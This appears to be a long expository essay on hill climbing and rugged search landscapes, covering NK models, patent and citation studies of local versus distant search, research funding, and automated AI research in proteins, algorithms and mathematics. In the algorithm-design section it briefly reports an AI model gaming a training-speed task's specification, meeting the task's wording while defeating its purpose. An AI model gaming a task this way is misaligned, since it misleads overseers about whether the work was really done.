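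Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, tested something similar on a computer model of RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape when some of its letters pair up. Ten rules are possible for which of the four letters can pair. The rule determines which shape each sequence folds into, and so which shapes are one mutation apart. The researchers assigned each shape a random quality and simulated evolution under each rule. The results depended strongly on the rule. Under the rule that most natural RNA follows, over 80% of populations found the best shape, which put that rule among the top three.

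### What a searcher gains by understanding a failure

An agent that can diagnose a failure from the training log, an ability Wen and colleagues contrasted with evolutionary search, can also cross the valley between two peaks. Suppose a new training method works only with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), and either change alone makes the results worse. A program that changes one thing at a time will reject both. An agent that learns from the log that the adjustments were too large can make both changes together, without testing thousands of pairs.

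Logs can also help on a plateau. If a program has to pass ten steps to score anything, failing at the second step and failing at the ninth both score zero. The error message shows which step failed, so an agent can tell that it is making progress and, in effect, climb a second measure that the official score leaves out. This only works if the log contains a clue about the cause of the failure. A log of attempts to guess a lock's combination, for example, would show only that the lock was still shut.

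People already search this way. Vuculescu and colleagues report that people in several experiments changed about 2.5 components at a time. They also studied people solving a puzzle made of blocks within blocks. With eight yes-or-no choices, the puzzle has 16 local optima for a climber that changes one choice at a time. The human solvers moved whole blocks, and the landscape was much smoother for a program that used the same moves. But the researchers wrote the program after watching people solve that puzzle, so the result doesn't show how quickly a searcher would find the right moves for a new one.

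A searcher can also use earlier results to predict untested ones. According to the review *How far can you go?*, about 1,400 of the working DHFR variants, or 7.8%, gave 90% of the predictive power available from the data. A searcher could use such predictions to pick out promising variants several changes away and skip the valley in between. On a less regular landscape, the predictions would be worse and more of the jumps would fail.

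All this weakens the case that ruggedness must stop automated research. But each wrong diagnosis still uses up a trial, and there can be many wrong diagnoses among 4,950 possible pairs.

### Several searchers

On the same rugged landscape, one climber may get stuck while another succeeds, depending on where each starts. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, simulated a population of firms in which the features of each firm interact. *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination* (2024) describes this as moving the NK model from genes to the design of organisations. A firm's initial form had a lasting effect because it influenced which peak the firm found. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) conclude that local adaptation drives firms to the nearest peak, which may be far from the best.

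A group of searchers is more likely to reach a high peak than a single searcher, as long as they start in different places. On the TetR landscape, a single climb from a random start has about a 20% chance of reaching a high peak. The chance that at least one of n independent climbs reaches one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five climbs and 89% for ten. If all ten start from the same variant and follow the same path, the chance stays at 20%.

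The searchers could also share what they find, and the speed of sharing affects how well they do. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, simulated agents working on a complex problem, with the less successful ones copying the more successful. When information spread quickly through the network, the agents did better in the short run and worse in the long run. Slow communication gave them time to explore different solutions before they all adopted the same one. So the best speed of sharing depends on the deadline, and a two-day project may be right to share quickly.

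Reia and colleagues found that copying can remove the entire benefit of working together. They generated 100 NK landscapes with 12 components for each of several values of K, and ran 1,000 searches on each landscape. In every round, the searchers copied one component from the best solution in the group and then made a few random changes. At the best settings, this was about 20 times as efficient as blind guessing on smooth landscapes. On rugged landscapes with K=9, blind guessing did at least as well for every group size. Large groups could do especially badly because the whole group would gather on one local optimum, which the researchers compare to groupthink. Limiting who can copy whom reduces the problem, as does letting the searchers move around and meet different partners.

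A search can get trapped on a local peak and still find a good solution. The landscape used in *Mobility helps problem-solving systems to avoid Groupthink* (2018) had 50 peaks. The best peak had a quality of 0.783, the average peak 0.682, and the average solution 0.508. A group that started from an average solution and got stuck on an average peak would therefore still have made over 60% of the possible improvement.

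Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Mason and Watts had groups of 16 people search for the best spot on a map over the web, with different patterns of communication. Groups with efficient networks did better than those with inefficient ones, even though this kind of problem was supposed to favour slow sharing. One possible reason is that the players didn't behave like the simulated agents. Vuculescu and colleagues note that the players made use of the similarity in scores between nearby points, so a player who copied a good location could then search usefully around it. But Brackbill, in *The Network Structure of Collective Innovation*, found that less efficient networks did improve performance on complex problems, as Lazer and Friedman had predicted.

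Sharing facts and sharing answers may have different effects. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, also put people into networks of 16 and gave them a complex problem. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, people gathered more varied information but produced less varied theories. A group might therefore benefit from pooling its experimental results early and letting its members interpret them separately for a while. The five agents in Chen and colleagues' deception run could see one another's attempts from the start, so it matters how varied their ideas remained.

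### Is the NK model a fair picture of real problems?

Social scientists who use the NK model often treat K, or K divided by N, as a measure of how hard a problem is. Vuculescu and colleagues object that this number cannot distinguish a plateau from a slope or show whether a problem is deceptive, meaning that most uphill paths lead away from the best solution.

A landscape can be deceptive with only two peaks. Suppose a solution has ten yes-or-no choices and earns one point for every "no", but ten "yes" answers earn 11 points. Almost every climb will end at ten "no" answers, which earn 10 points. Even a climber that always takes the biggest improvement will find the best solution from only 11 of the 1,024 starting points: the solution itself and the ten that differ from it by one choice. Vuculescu and colleagues expect deception to be common in innovation, because innovations are often systems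 made of smaller systems. Each part may have several equally good versions, and only some of those fit together.

An alternative measure is the correlation between a solution's quality and its distance from the best solution. If quality rises as the distance shrinks, hill climbing should work. If there is no correlation, the search is close to guessing, and if quality falls as the distance shrinks, the landscape is deceptive. NK landscapes with K up to about 3 are easy by this measure, but the correlation quickly approaches zero as K increases further. Calculating the correlation requires knowing the best solution, so it is of little use for an unsolved problem. It can also make a landscape with large connected plateaus look very rugged.

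Vuculescu and colleagues' other main objection is that the model usually assumes a searcher who changes one component at a time, which is reasonable for mutations but not for people. The landscape changes with the moves available, so whether a problem is rugged depends on who is searching and how. They therefore want researchers to study what real problems look like before choosing a value of K.

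Biologists disagree about how badly the model fits the landscapes they have measured. Papkou and colleagues think their DHFR results contradict it and call for more realistic models. Li and Zhang used another simple model, in which quality falls steadily with distance from the best solution, plus random variation. After they matched this model to each real landscape's size and number of peaks, real climbs generally did about as well as it predicted, or worse.

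The link between interdependence and local optima has held up better than the use of K as a measure of difficulty. *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2007) simulated many patterns of dependence between components. When the pattern stayed the same, adding interactions always produced more local optima. The number of interactions is a less reliable guide when comparing problems with different patterns. The measured landscapes loosely fit the link between interdependence and local optima. In the DHFR region, 12.5% of pairs of mutations were harmful separately but helpful together, compared with 30% at the TetR site, where far fewer climbs succeeded.

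One practical test on a real research problem is to start several independent searches from very different methods and compare their final scores. If all the scores are similarly high, local optima are probably not the main obstacle for that kind of searcher. If the scores vary widely, the starting point matters and more varied starts are worth trying. In either case, there could still be a much better solution that none of the searches came near.

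## What patents, papers and experiments show about local and distant search

Models show how a searcher would fare on a given landscape, but not how people actually search. Researchers have studied this by watching volunteers solve artificial puzzles and by using patents and scientific papers as records of how people search in their work. The volunteers tended to abandon good solutions too early, while working scientists and inventors mostly stay close to what they know.

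### Volunteers on artificial landscapes

In *Search on Rugged Landscapes* (2014), Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher gave volunteers tasks generated with the NK model. The volunteers stayed close to their current solution after a success and searched gradually farther away as failures mounted. Task complexity affected this behaviour only indirectly, by changing how often attempts succeeded.

They also stopped looking for local improvements too early. Suppose a solution has ten components, and changing exactly one of them would improve it. A searcher who tests changes to five components and then tries something completely different will miss the improvement half the time. A program can avoid this mistake by keeping a list of the changes it has not yet tested.

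In Vuculescu's *Searching far away from the lamp-post* (2017), volunteers worked on a puzzle with a hierarchical structure, in which some parts belong together. They took small steps and random leaps, but as they learned how the puzzle worked, they also began to make what Vuculescu calls model-based moves, chosen using their idea of which parts belonged together. Vuculescu then fitted a simulation to their behaviour. On all but trivial problems, the simulated searchers did better if they were quick to abandon a path that wasn't working.

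This seems to contradict Billinger and colleagues, whose volunteers gave up too soon, but the searchers were probably giving up different things. Someone who leaves a good solution with half its neighbours untested misses easy chances to improve it. Dropping a wrong idea about the structure of a puzzle loses very little, because the results collected so far can also help in judging the next idea.

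A wasted attempt took volunteers only a few minutes, so neither experiment shows how people behave when failure could have serious consequences, such as a young scientist losing a career after wasting two years.

### Estimating interdependence from patents

In *Technology as a complex adaptive system* (2001), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson proposed an indirect way to tell whether inventors face a rugged landscape. The US patent office assigns each patent to one or more subclasses, which are narrow categories of technology. Fleming and Sorenson treated these subclasses as the invention's components and used how inventors had combined them before to estimate how strongly they depend on one another.

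*Industries’ Potential for Interdependency and Profitability*, which extends the measure to whole industries, describes the calculation in two steps:

1. For each subclass, count the different subclasses that have appeared with it in earlier patents, and divide by the number of patents that used it. The result is its ease of recombination.
2. For each patent, take the inverse of this number for every subclass and average the results. This is the patent's interdependence.

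Suppose inventors have used one subclass in 100 patents, alongside 80 different partners, so its ease of recombination is 80/100, or 0.8. They have used another subclass equally often, but always with some of the same ten partners, so its ease of recombination is 10/100, or 0.1. A patent whose subclasses all resemble the first would have an interdependence of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If they all resemble the second, it would be 1/0.1, or 10. The reasoning is that parts which work with almost anything have few delicate connections, while parts that always appear with the same partners probably need those partners.

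Fleming and Sorenson checked the measure by asking inventors how much they would have to alter the rest of an invention if they changed one part. The answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measure, so it accounted for about 9% of their variation. The reported significance level implies that only about 50 inventors replied. Across industries, the measure had a correlation of 0.26 with an older one based on a survey of research managers. Both measures rank the makers of cookies and crackers above the makers of semiconductors. That ranking is a reason not to rely heavily on either number, although baking may well involve more interdependence than outsiders expect.

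Broekel (2017), in *Measuring technological complexity*, raises the more basic objection that the patent record doesn't show whether inventors avoid a combination because it is difficult or because nobody wants it. For example, putting a car's navigation system into a horse-drawn chariot would be fairly easy, but hardly anyone has done so because there is no market for it.

The measure may also rise without any change in technology. A subclass can be combined with each possible partner for the first time only once, so the number of different partners per patent tends to fall as patents accumulate. In *Industries’ Potential for Interdependency and Profitability*, the measure averaged 44 across 109 industries in 1988 and 54 over the period from 1988 to 1996. The paper attributes changes of this kind to inventors refining old combinations and finding new ones, but some of the increase could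 come from the accumulation of patents alone.

Broekel instead draws a network of the pieces of knowledge that a technology combines and measures how irregular the network is. A star-shaped network, in which every piece connects to one central piece, can be described briefly. A random network has no such pattern, so Broekel counts it as the most complex. Using European patents from 1980 to 2013, Broekel tested five measures against four widely accepted facts, such as that technologies become more complex over time and that complex ones require more research. The new measure matched these facts at least as well as the older ones. However, there is no objective standard for choosing between the measures.

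Broekel's measure of complexity cannot stand in for K. A network in which every piece connects to every other is simple by Broekel's definition because it is easy to describe, but in the NK model it produces the most rugged landscape. A technology can therefore be complex by Broekel's measure and still be easy to search in the NK model.

*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) uses the words in the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2021 to estimate how closely 128 technology sectors are linked. Using words avoids some problems with citations, but the study measures dependence between sectors, not between the parts of one invention.

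### Interdependence and successful inventions

In a 2001 study of roughly 17,000 US patents granted during two months of 1990, Fleming and Sorenson compared each invention's interdependence with the number of later patents that cited it. Inventions with moderate interdependence tended to receive the most citations, and those that combined highly interdependent parts received fewer. This resembles the rise and fall in Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, and Fleming and Sorenson borrowed their term for the decline, the complexity catastrophe.

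The resemblance is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. An inventor may cite a patent because it was useful or famous, or because the law requires disclosing similar inventions. *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation* (2012) notes that attorneys and patent examiners add many of the citations. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* adds that applicants in several fields cite strategically and that counts may not be comparable between fields or periods. A patent that combines parts in a narrow specialty could also receive few citations because few people work in that specialty.

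Later research gives mixed support. A study of 109 industries found that individual firms' profits peak at moderate interdependence, but it could not confirm this pattern for industry averages. *Industries’ Potential for Interdependency and Profitability*, which covers 135 industries, later found the pattern in the averages too. Profits are a poor measure of search, though. When parts are independent, most firms find a good design and competition then removes the profit, so low profits at low interdependence are consistent with very successful search.

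In *The Roots of Invention*, Monroe (2023) studied entire technological domains and found that the rate of invention rises as knowledge becomes more interdependent, the opposite of what earlier work concluded. Both results can be true, because Monroe measured how much people invent, while Fleming and Sorenson measured how often others cite each invention. A field whose parts are closely connected might produce many patents of modest influence. Anyone who claims that interdependence slows research therefore has to specify whether it reduces the number of inventions or their influence.

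### How a theory can serve as a map

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, found that scientific knowledge helped inventors most when the parts of an invention were highly interdependent. They took citations to sources other than patents as evidence that an inventor had used science, and they estimated the difficulty of each invention from how its patent subclasses had been combined before.

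A theory, like a good diagnosis, helps on a rugged landscape because it can point to several changes that work only together. It only has to be accurate enough to narrow the candidates to a number that is practical to test.

Fleming and Sorenson identify three ways science changes a search. It can lead inventors more directly to a good combination, rule out dead ends, and give them a reason to continue after repeated failures. Their 2003 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, gives examples of all three.

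Hewlett-Packard's inkjet printer depended on finding a working combination of ink chemistry, heating-element layout and electrical signal shape, which all affected one another. Lord Kelvin had published the basic idea in 1867, and IBM, Xerox and others later spent millions of dollars on it without producing a reliable machine. After a technician, John Vaught, made the initial breakthrough, his colleagues studied how bubbles form in superheated liquids by reading journals, calling friends at the California Institute of Technology and writing their own simulations.

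Lord Corporation, a maker of adhesives and dampers, spent years trying to build an adjustable damper from fluids that thicken in an electric field. Dave Carlson, an engineer there, then calculated from theory that even the best possible version would be impractical, so the company switched to fluids that respond to a magnetic field. Its products eventually included shock absorbers for cars and earthquake dampers for buildings.

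Because of a theory about how brain cells take up serotonin, David Wong of Eli Lilly kept studying a group of compounds related to the allergy drug Benadryl after they had shown no promise against depression. That work led to Prozac. A simple rule such as "give up after ten failures" would have stopped Wong too early and Lord Corporation much too late.

These are success stories chosen in hindsight. Scientists have also persisted for years because of theories that turned out to be wrong, but business magazines rarely cover those projects. The statistical evidence is stronger. According to the Sloan article, inventions made with the help of science were on average twice as important, judged by citations, as those made by recombining independent parts. But the two groups differed in the type of problem as well as the method, so the comparison does not show how the same inventors would have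 done on the same problem without the science. Inventors who read journals may also have more money, better training or more ambitious employers.

Inventors who have no map can try many variations and test each one, which Fleming and Sorenson call shotgun sampling. In their example, Thomas Edison's laboratory tried about 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum pressure, voltage and bulb shape, and judged each one by how long the bulb stayed lit. The method needs cheap ways to produce variations and accurate tests. Drug companies could produce variations cheaply, but their tests weren't accurate enough. They tested huge numbers of compounds on simple cell cultures, which often failed to predict the effect on patients, so they discovered many failures only in expensive clinical trials.

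Automated research loops can run trials quickly and easily, as Edison's laboratory did, but an agent that has read the literature may also have a theory of where to search. The combination can be powerful, since people also learn theories partly from experiments. *Bounded Rationality, Cognitive Maps, and Trial and Error Learning* describes problem solving as theorising and trial and error together. It notes that in fields such as medicine, practice often improves first because people learn to make finer distinctions and better control what they do, which then makes better theory possible. On this view, a more precise test can help researchers develop theory as well as score results.

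### How far scientists and inventors usually go

Most search outside the laboratory is fairly local. According to the Santa Fe Institute, about 40% of US patents since 1790 refine an existing combination of technologies without adding to it. Most of the others combine existing technologies in a new way, and only a few introduce a new one. Scientists behave similarly. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* reports that few scientists leave their original research focus, and that those who leave do so gradually and take favourite topics with them.

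Laursen (2012) explains that firms find it hard to search more widely because managers have limited attention and distant search means working with unfamiliar people in unfamiliar fields. Researchers can measure how far a firm has moved by comparing its technology with that of its rivals. *Local Search and the Evolution of Technological Capabilities* (1996) did this for the ten largest Japanese semiconductor producers, using a network to show how their positions changed between 1982 and 1992.

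The most detailed evidence about scientists comes from biomedical chemistry. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, final version 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed 6.5 million abstracts from the medical database MEDLINE. They built a network that links two chemicals once they have appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network had about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million links.

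Each new article then either repeats known links or adds to the network. A jump adds a chemical that is new to the network. A new link is a consolidation if it joins two chemicals in the same cluster and a bridge if it joins chemicals in different clusters. The clusters correspond roughly to subfields, so a bridge is the closest thing in this scheme to distant search.

| Strategy | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations in three years | Success rate needed to match "repeat" |
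|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | the same |
| New link between known chemicals | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% as high |
| Jump to a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% as high |

The shares hardly changed over 25 years, although the number of unexplored pairs of chemicals for every known link rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Many of those pairs are surely not worth studying, but Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were not taking full advantage of the new possibilities and were concentrating more and more on established knowledge.

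The last column of the table shows how often a risky project must succeed to earn as many citations on average as one that repeats known links. If 80% of projects that repeat known links end in a publication, a project that looks for a new link must succeed 61% of the time, and a jump must succeed 52% of the time. Foster and colleagues thought that risky projects probably succeed less often than this. If so, a scientist would earn more citations on average by repeating known links.

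However, they could not observe the failures, because MEDLINE does not record projects that never produce a paper. They thought success rates as high as those in the table were unlikely, but they did not measure them. The often-repeated conclusion that innovative research isn't worthwhile on average therefore depends on that judgement.

### Unusual combinations and late recognition

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers from across all of science. For every pair of journals in a list, they calculated whether scientists cite the two together more or less often than chance would predict. Two genetics journals make a conventional pair, while a genetics journal and a linguistics journal make an unusual one. Papers with mostly very conventional pairs and a few highly unusual ones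 were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited.

In landscape terms, such a paper keeps most of a working solution and makes a few distant changes. But a reference list is a very rough record of an idea, because a paper can cite a distant field in passing, or propose something radical while citing only closely related work.

Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans repeated the analysis with a different database in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects* (2014) and found that differences between disciplines explained part of the pattern. Journals such as Nature and Science publish work from every field and attract many citations, so citing them can affect both sides of the comparison.

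Foster and colleagues also compared typical papers with 241,000 articles by winners of 137 scientific prizes. The prize winners introduced new chemicals more often and made more new links within clusters. They stood out less for bridging clusters. So an important result can make a new connection and still be close in subject to existing work.

Unusual work may take years to gain recognition. *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, examined all the research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Highly novel papers appeared in less prestigious journals and were less likely than others to be highly cited in the first few years. In the long run, they were more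 likely to be in the top 1% by citations, and the extra citations came mainly from other fields.

This finding weakens the argument that risky research is not worthwhile. Foster and colleagues counted only citations from each paper's first three years. If novel papers receive more of their citations later, the averages for new links and jumps are too low. Those projects could then match the safe ones at a higher failure rate than the table implies.

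Slow recognition is a more serious problem for hill climbing, which discards ideas that score badly at first. Longer tests would help, but each trial would take longer, so fewer could be run.

### Why a low average can still be worth it

Foster and colleagues found that citation counts vary more among papers with rare strategies, and Wang and colleagues found the same for novel papers. High variance can make a strategy look better than it is. Suppose a safe project always gets ten citations, while a risky one gets 80 citations one time in ten and none otherwise. The risky project averages only eight. But every paper with 80 citations comes from a risky project, so anyone who studies only famous papers will conclude that risky projects get more citations on average.

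A searcher who runs many projects and needs only the best result should still prefer the risky ones. Ten safe projects give a best result of ten citations. Ten risky projects have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, so their best result averages about 52 citations. Individual scientists can rarely take this approach because they can't run ten projects at once and withstand nine failures. A funder can do both, as can a team of AI agents that keeps the best of 150 attempts.

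The advantage depends on recognising the success. If scores contain a lot of random error, the highest of many may belong to an ordinary method that scored well by chance, and a strategy with noisy results will produce more of these false winners. A score can also greatly distort the size of a success. The Sloan article cites research in which a patent with 14 citations was worth 100 times as much as one with eight.

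### Funders that tolerate failure

If scientists avoid risky projects because failure would hurt their careers, scientists with more patient funders should take on more risky projects. Foster and colleagues recommend separating job security from productivity, as Bell Labs did, and funding people instead of projects. Evans says in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* that scientists funded this way could spread risk sensibly across all their work.

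Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this idea in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports biomedical scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health usually run for shorter periods, fund a defined project and are hard to renew after a failure. The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists without HHMI support who had won prestigious early-career awards.

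After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published about 40% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, and their topics changed more. We would expect more hits, more flops and new subjects if the funding encouraged distant search.

But HHMI looks for scientists who are about to do outstanding work, and its committees may see promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure and compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment, which removes some of this selection bias. HHMI investigators also receive generous funding and prestige. The study therefore supports the program as a whole, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from tolerance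 of failure.

### Whether AI narrows the search

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and the scientists working on it engaged with each other 22% less.

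The large differences between individuals probably exaggerate the benefit of AI, since productive scientists with good resources may be more likely to adopt it. The narrowing is much smaller but has a plausible cause. AI tools work best where there is already a lot of data, so scientists who use them have a reason to move to well-measured problems. These moves benefit each scientist but reduce how much the field as a whole explores.

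Most of the papers in that study predate AI agents that choose their own experiments, and the AI they used was mainly a tool for analysing data. Agents could widen the search because they can try unpopular ideas without risking a career. They could also narrow it further if thousands of copies of the same model draw on the same literature and choose the same directions.

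## Research fields compared

Hill climbing suits some research fields better than others. The landscape models and the evidence about human search point to five properties that matter:

- the cost of a trial, in time and money
- the fidelity of the score, meaning how closely it tracks what people want
- interdependence, which K measures in the NK model
- separability, or whether the problem divides into parts that people can solve and check one at a time
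- the reward for distant moves, allowing for how often they fail

No study has ranked whole fields by K. The patent-based measure of interdependence covers industries, and it only weakly matches what inventors report. Much of the comparison below is therefore judgement. Entries marked M rest on at least one measurement, usually of a single molecule, program or experiment, and those marked J are judgements.

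| Property | Proteins and drugs | Algorithm design | Mathematics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | High in the laboratory, low for a computer prediction (J) | Low, often just the cost of running a program (J) | Low for checking a formal proof (J) | Five minutes for a small test, 3,000 chip-hours for a project (M) |
| Fidelity of the score | Good for the property tested, weaker for the effect on patients (J) | High if the test is hard to cheat (J) | Exact for the formal statement, by design | Moderate, because luck can raise a score (M) |
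| Interdependence | K of 3 or less in several molecules, higher in others (M) | Varies widely (J) | High within an argument, low between finished lemmas (J) | Low among the small edits that one agent kept (M) |
| Separability | Partial (J) | Partial (J) | High once someone has divided up the proof (M) | High for small gains, low for new methods (J) |
| Reward for distant moves | Low without a good predictive model (J) | Uncertain (J) | High, because the check rejects failures (J) | Occasionally high (M) |

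The machine learning column matters most for alignment, since most alignment experiments train or test machine learning models.

### Proteins and drugs

There are far too many possible molecules to test them all. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* (Kell, 2012) gives the example of DNA strands 30 letters long. There are about 10^18 of them, and a chip with a 5-micrometre-wide spot for each would cover 29 square kilometres. The number of possible drug molecules may be around 10^60.

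Biologists often search for better proteins by directed evolution, which is hill climbing in a laboratory. They make random changes to a gene, let cells produce the altered proteins, measure how well each one works, and start the next round from the best. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes, which a laboratory might manage to test, but about 16 million double changes and 30 billion triple ones.

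Changing a molecule one site at a time can improve it a lot if its sites have little effect on one another. The review *How far can you go?* collects several estimates of K, the number of other sites that influence each site's effect, which suggest that this is sometimes the case. Researchers tested all 1,048,576 possible ten-letter aptamers (short strands of DNA or RNA that can stick to a target), and the results fitted a K below 1. Estimates for protein folding range from 1 to 3. All of these are far below the 40 or so that Kauffman and Weinberger needed for antibodies. But other proteins have much more rugged landscapes, so a few low estimates don't establish K for the whole field.

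Low interdependence between the sites in a protein would greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find the best one. If no site affected any other, a biologist could find the best protein of 300 amino acids in 6,000 tests, by trying all 20 amino acids at each site. Testing every pair of sites would take about 18 million. According to *How far can you go?*, sorting the amino acids into five types would cut this to one or two million, and leaving out pairs of sites that are unlikely to interact could cut it to 100,000 or fewer. A computer model trained on those tests could predict the rest of the landscape. This assumes that an interaction among three sites behaves roughly like three interactions between pairs, which may not hold for every protein.

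Without such a model, distant moves do badly. In a toy problem from the same review, a string of 100 letters scores points for the alphabetical distance between neighbouring letters. The maximum score is 2,376. A random string scored 771, and the best of 10^15 random strings would score only about 1,533. Chemists sometimes succeed with "scaffold hopping", moving to a drug with a different core structure, but they have chemical knowledge to guide them.

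Small steps also have limits. Kell cites a simulation in which the search could reach nearly a third of the improved variants only by passing through worse ones. Chemists can get around some of this by dividing the problem. They look for small fragments that each bind weakly to the target, then join or alter the promising ones. Each round needs only a few hundred molecules, while a drug company's library may hold millions.

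Biologists can also do most of the search on a computer. One team wanted *E. coli* to make more valine, an amino acid. It used a model of the cell to search roughly 100 million combinations of three enzymes, and only then made the changes in real bacteria.

A laboratory test usually measures its target property well, but a drug has to do several things at once. It must bind tightly, avoid harming the patient and survive long enough in the body to work. Kell notes that a search gets closer to random as people add objectives. With enough of them, almost every candidate beats each of the others on at least one objective, so the scores rule out few candidates.

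AI may make this testing problem worse by producing ideas faster than laboratories can check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validation as the new bottleneck in science.

### Algorithm design

A computer can score a program by running it. For a sorting program, it can check that the output is in order and record how long the program took. Trials use few resources and need no human judgement, so this kind of programming is close to ideal for automated hill climbing.

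AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the better ones. The system produced improvements on mathematical and computing tasks, according to a survey of automated research by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

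Later systems apply the same idea to AI agents themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and uses their scores on programming benchmarks to decide which to keep. The search can return to an earlier branch when the current one stops improving. AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and tests each change on separate benchmarks.

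These searches can beat experts. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how a system called TTT-Discover rewrote TriMul, a calculation used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and beat the best human version by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task called the result "legit" and said that its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. Most human entries were weaker at fusing complex operations, which means combining several steps of a calculation into one.

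Programs vary too much in how interdependent their parts are for a single figure to be useful. Changing one constant may affect only a program's speed, while changing how the program stores its data can break every function that reads that data.

The score is also only as good as the rules behind it. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, AI agents tried to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, achieved the best result but also gamed the specification, satisfying the wording of the task while defeating its purpose.

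### Mathematics

AI proved several major open results in mathematics in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, although mathematicians are known for conceptual leaps, which might seem to make their field a poor one for automated search. Two others, about quantum Yang–Mills theory and four-dimensional spheres, give some idea of how much AI relied on concepts that people had already invented.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In 2026 an AI from OpenAI produced one, which settled half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five experts checked the proof before it was made public. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proof passed their tests,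 but that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The AI was therefore extending earlier human work, though this doesn't show how much it added.

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture said that if a smooth four-dimensional space can be stretched into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, it can be stretched into it without creases. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched into the ordinary sphere only with creases.

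The model produced two proofs. One uses Khovanov homology, a method for telling knots apart, and "lasagna modules", which extend the method to four-dimensional spaces. The mathematician Kim Morrison defined these modules with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison (2026) writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the proof follows a research programme Morrison had helped develop.

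The alternative proof counts non-abelian monopoles, which are solutions to equations borrowed from particle physics. Topologists have used similar equations since the 1980s. According to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), the results fill six papers and about 465 pages, with one of the papers on how to count the monopoles. The model may therefore have had to extend existing tools as well as apply them.

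On this evidence, both proofs mainly recombined and extended existing concepts, although the exotic spheres and the arguments that distinguish them from the ordinary sphere were new. Such a recombination could still be a very distant move, because a combination of familiar tools can be far from anything people have tried. Morrison wrote only a day after the date on the papers, and closer study may reveal newer ideas in them.

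These results show what AI can prove, but they are not evidence that it found the proofs by hill climbing, because a finished proof doesn't include the search that led to it.

### How exact checking makes up for ruggedness

Mathematics has an unusually reliable way to score results. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language, and a computer then checks every step. But a nearly complete proof fails this check just as an empty one does, so a hill-climbing search can't use the check alone to tell which failed attempts are closer to a full proof.

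An exact check makes wild guesses practical. Suppose one distant idea in a thousand works. A checker that wrongly passes 1% of the failures will accept about ten bad ideas for each good one, and somebody has to sort them out. An exact checker accepts only the good one, so a searcher can make thousands of distant attempts, discard nearly all of them and still trust what is left. This makes up for ruggedness, because a searcher that can recognise success anywhere doesn't have to reach it by uphill steps.

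Even with a reliable way to check results, automated hill climbing only works if the ideas it tries succeed reasonably often. A combination lock shows exactly whether a guess is right, but that doesn't help someone guessing at random, because almost every guess is wrong. AI did well in mathematics because it combined a reliable check with guesses that were much better than random.

Exact checking also helps people and agents divide the work. A long proof consists of lemmas, smaller results that Lean can check separately. Once a lemma passes, a mistake elsewhere can't make it false, and each new lemma is visible progress. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the AI company Axiom, describes an extreme example. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, and its original proof took about 100 mathematicians and some 15,000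 pages. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of agents that turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

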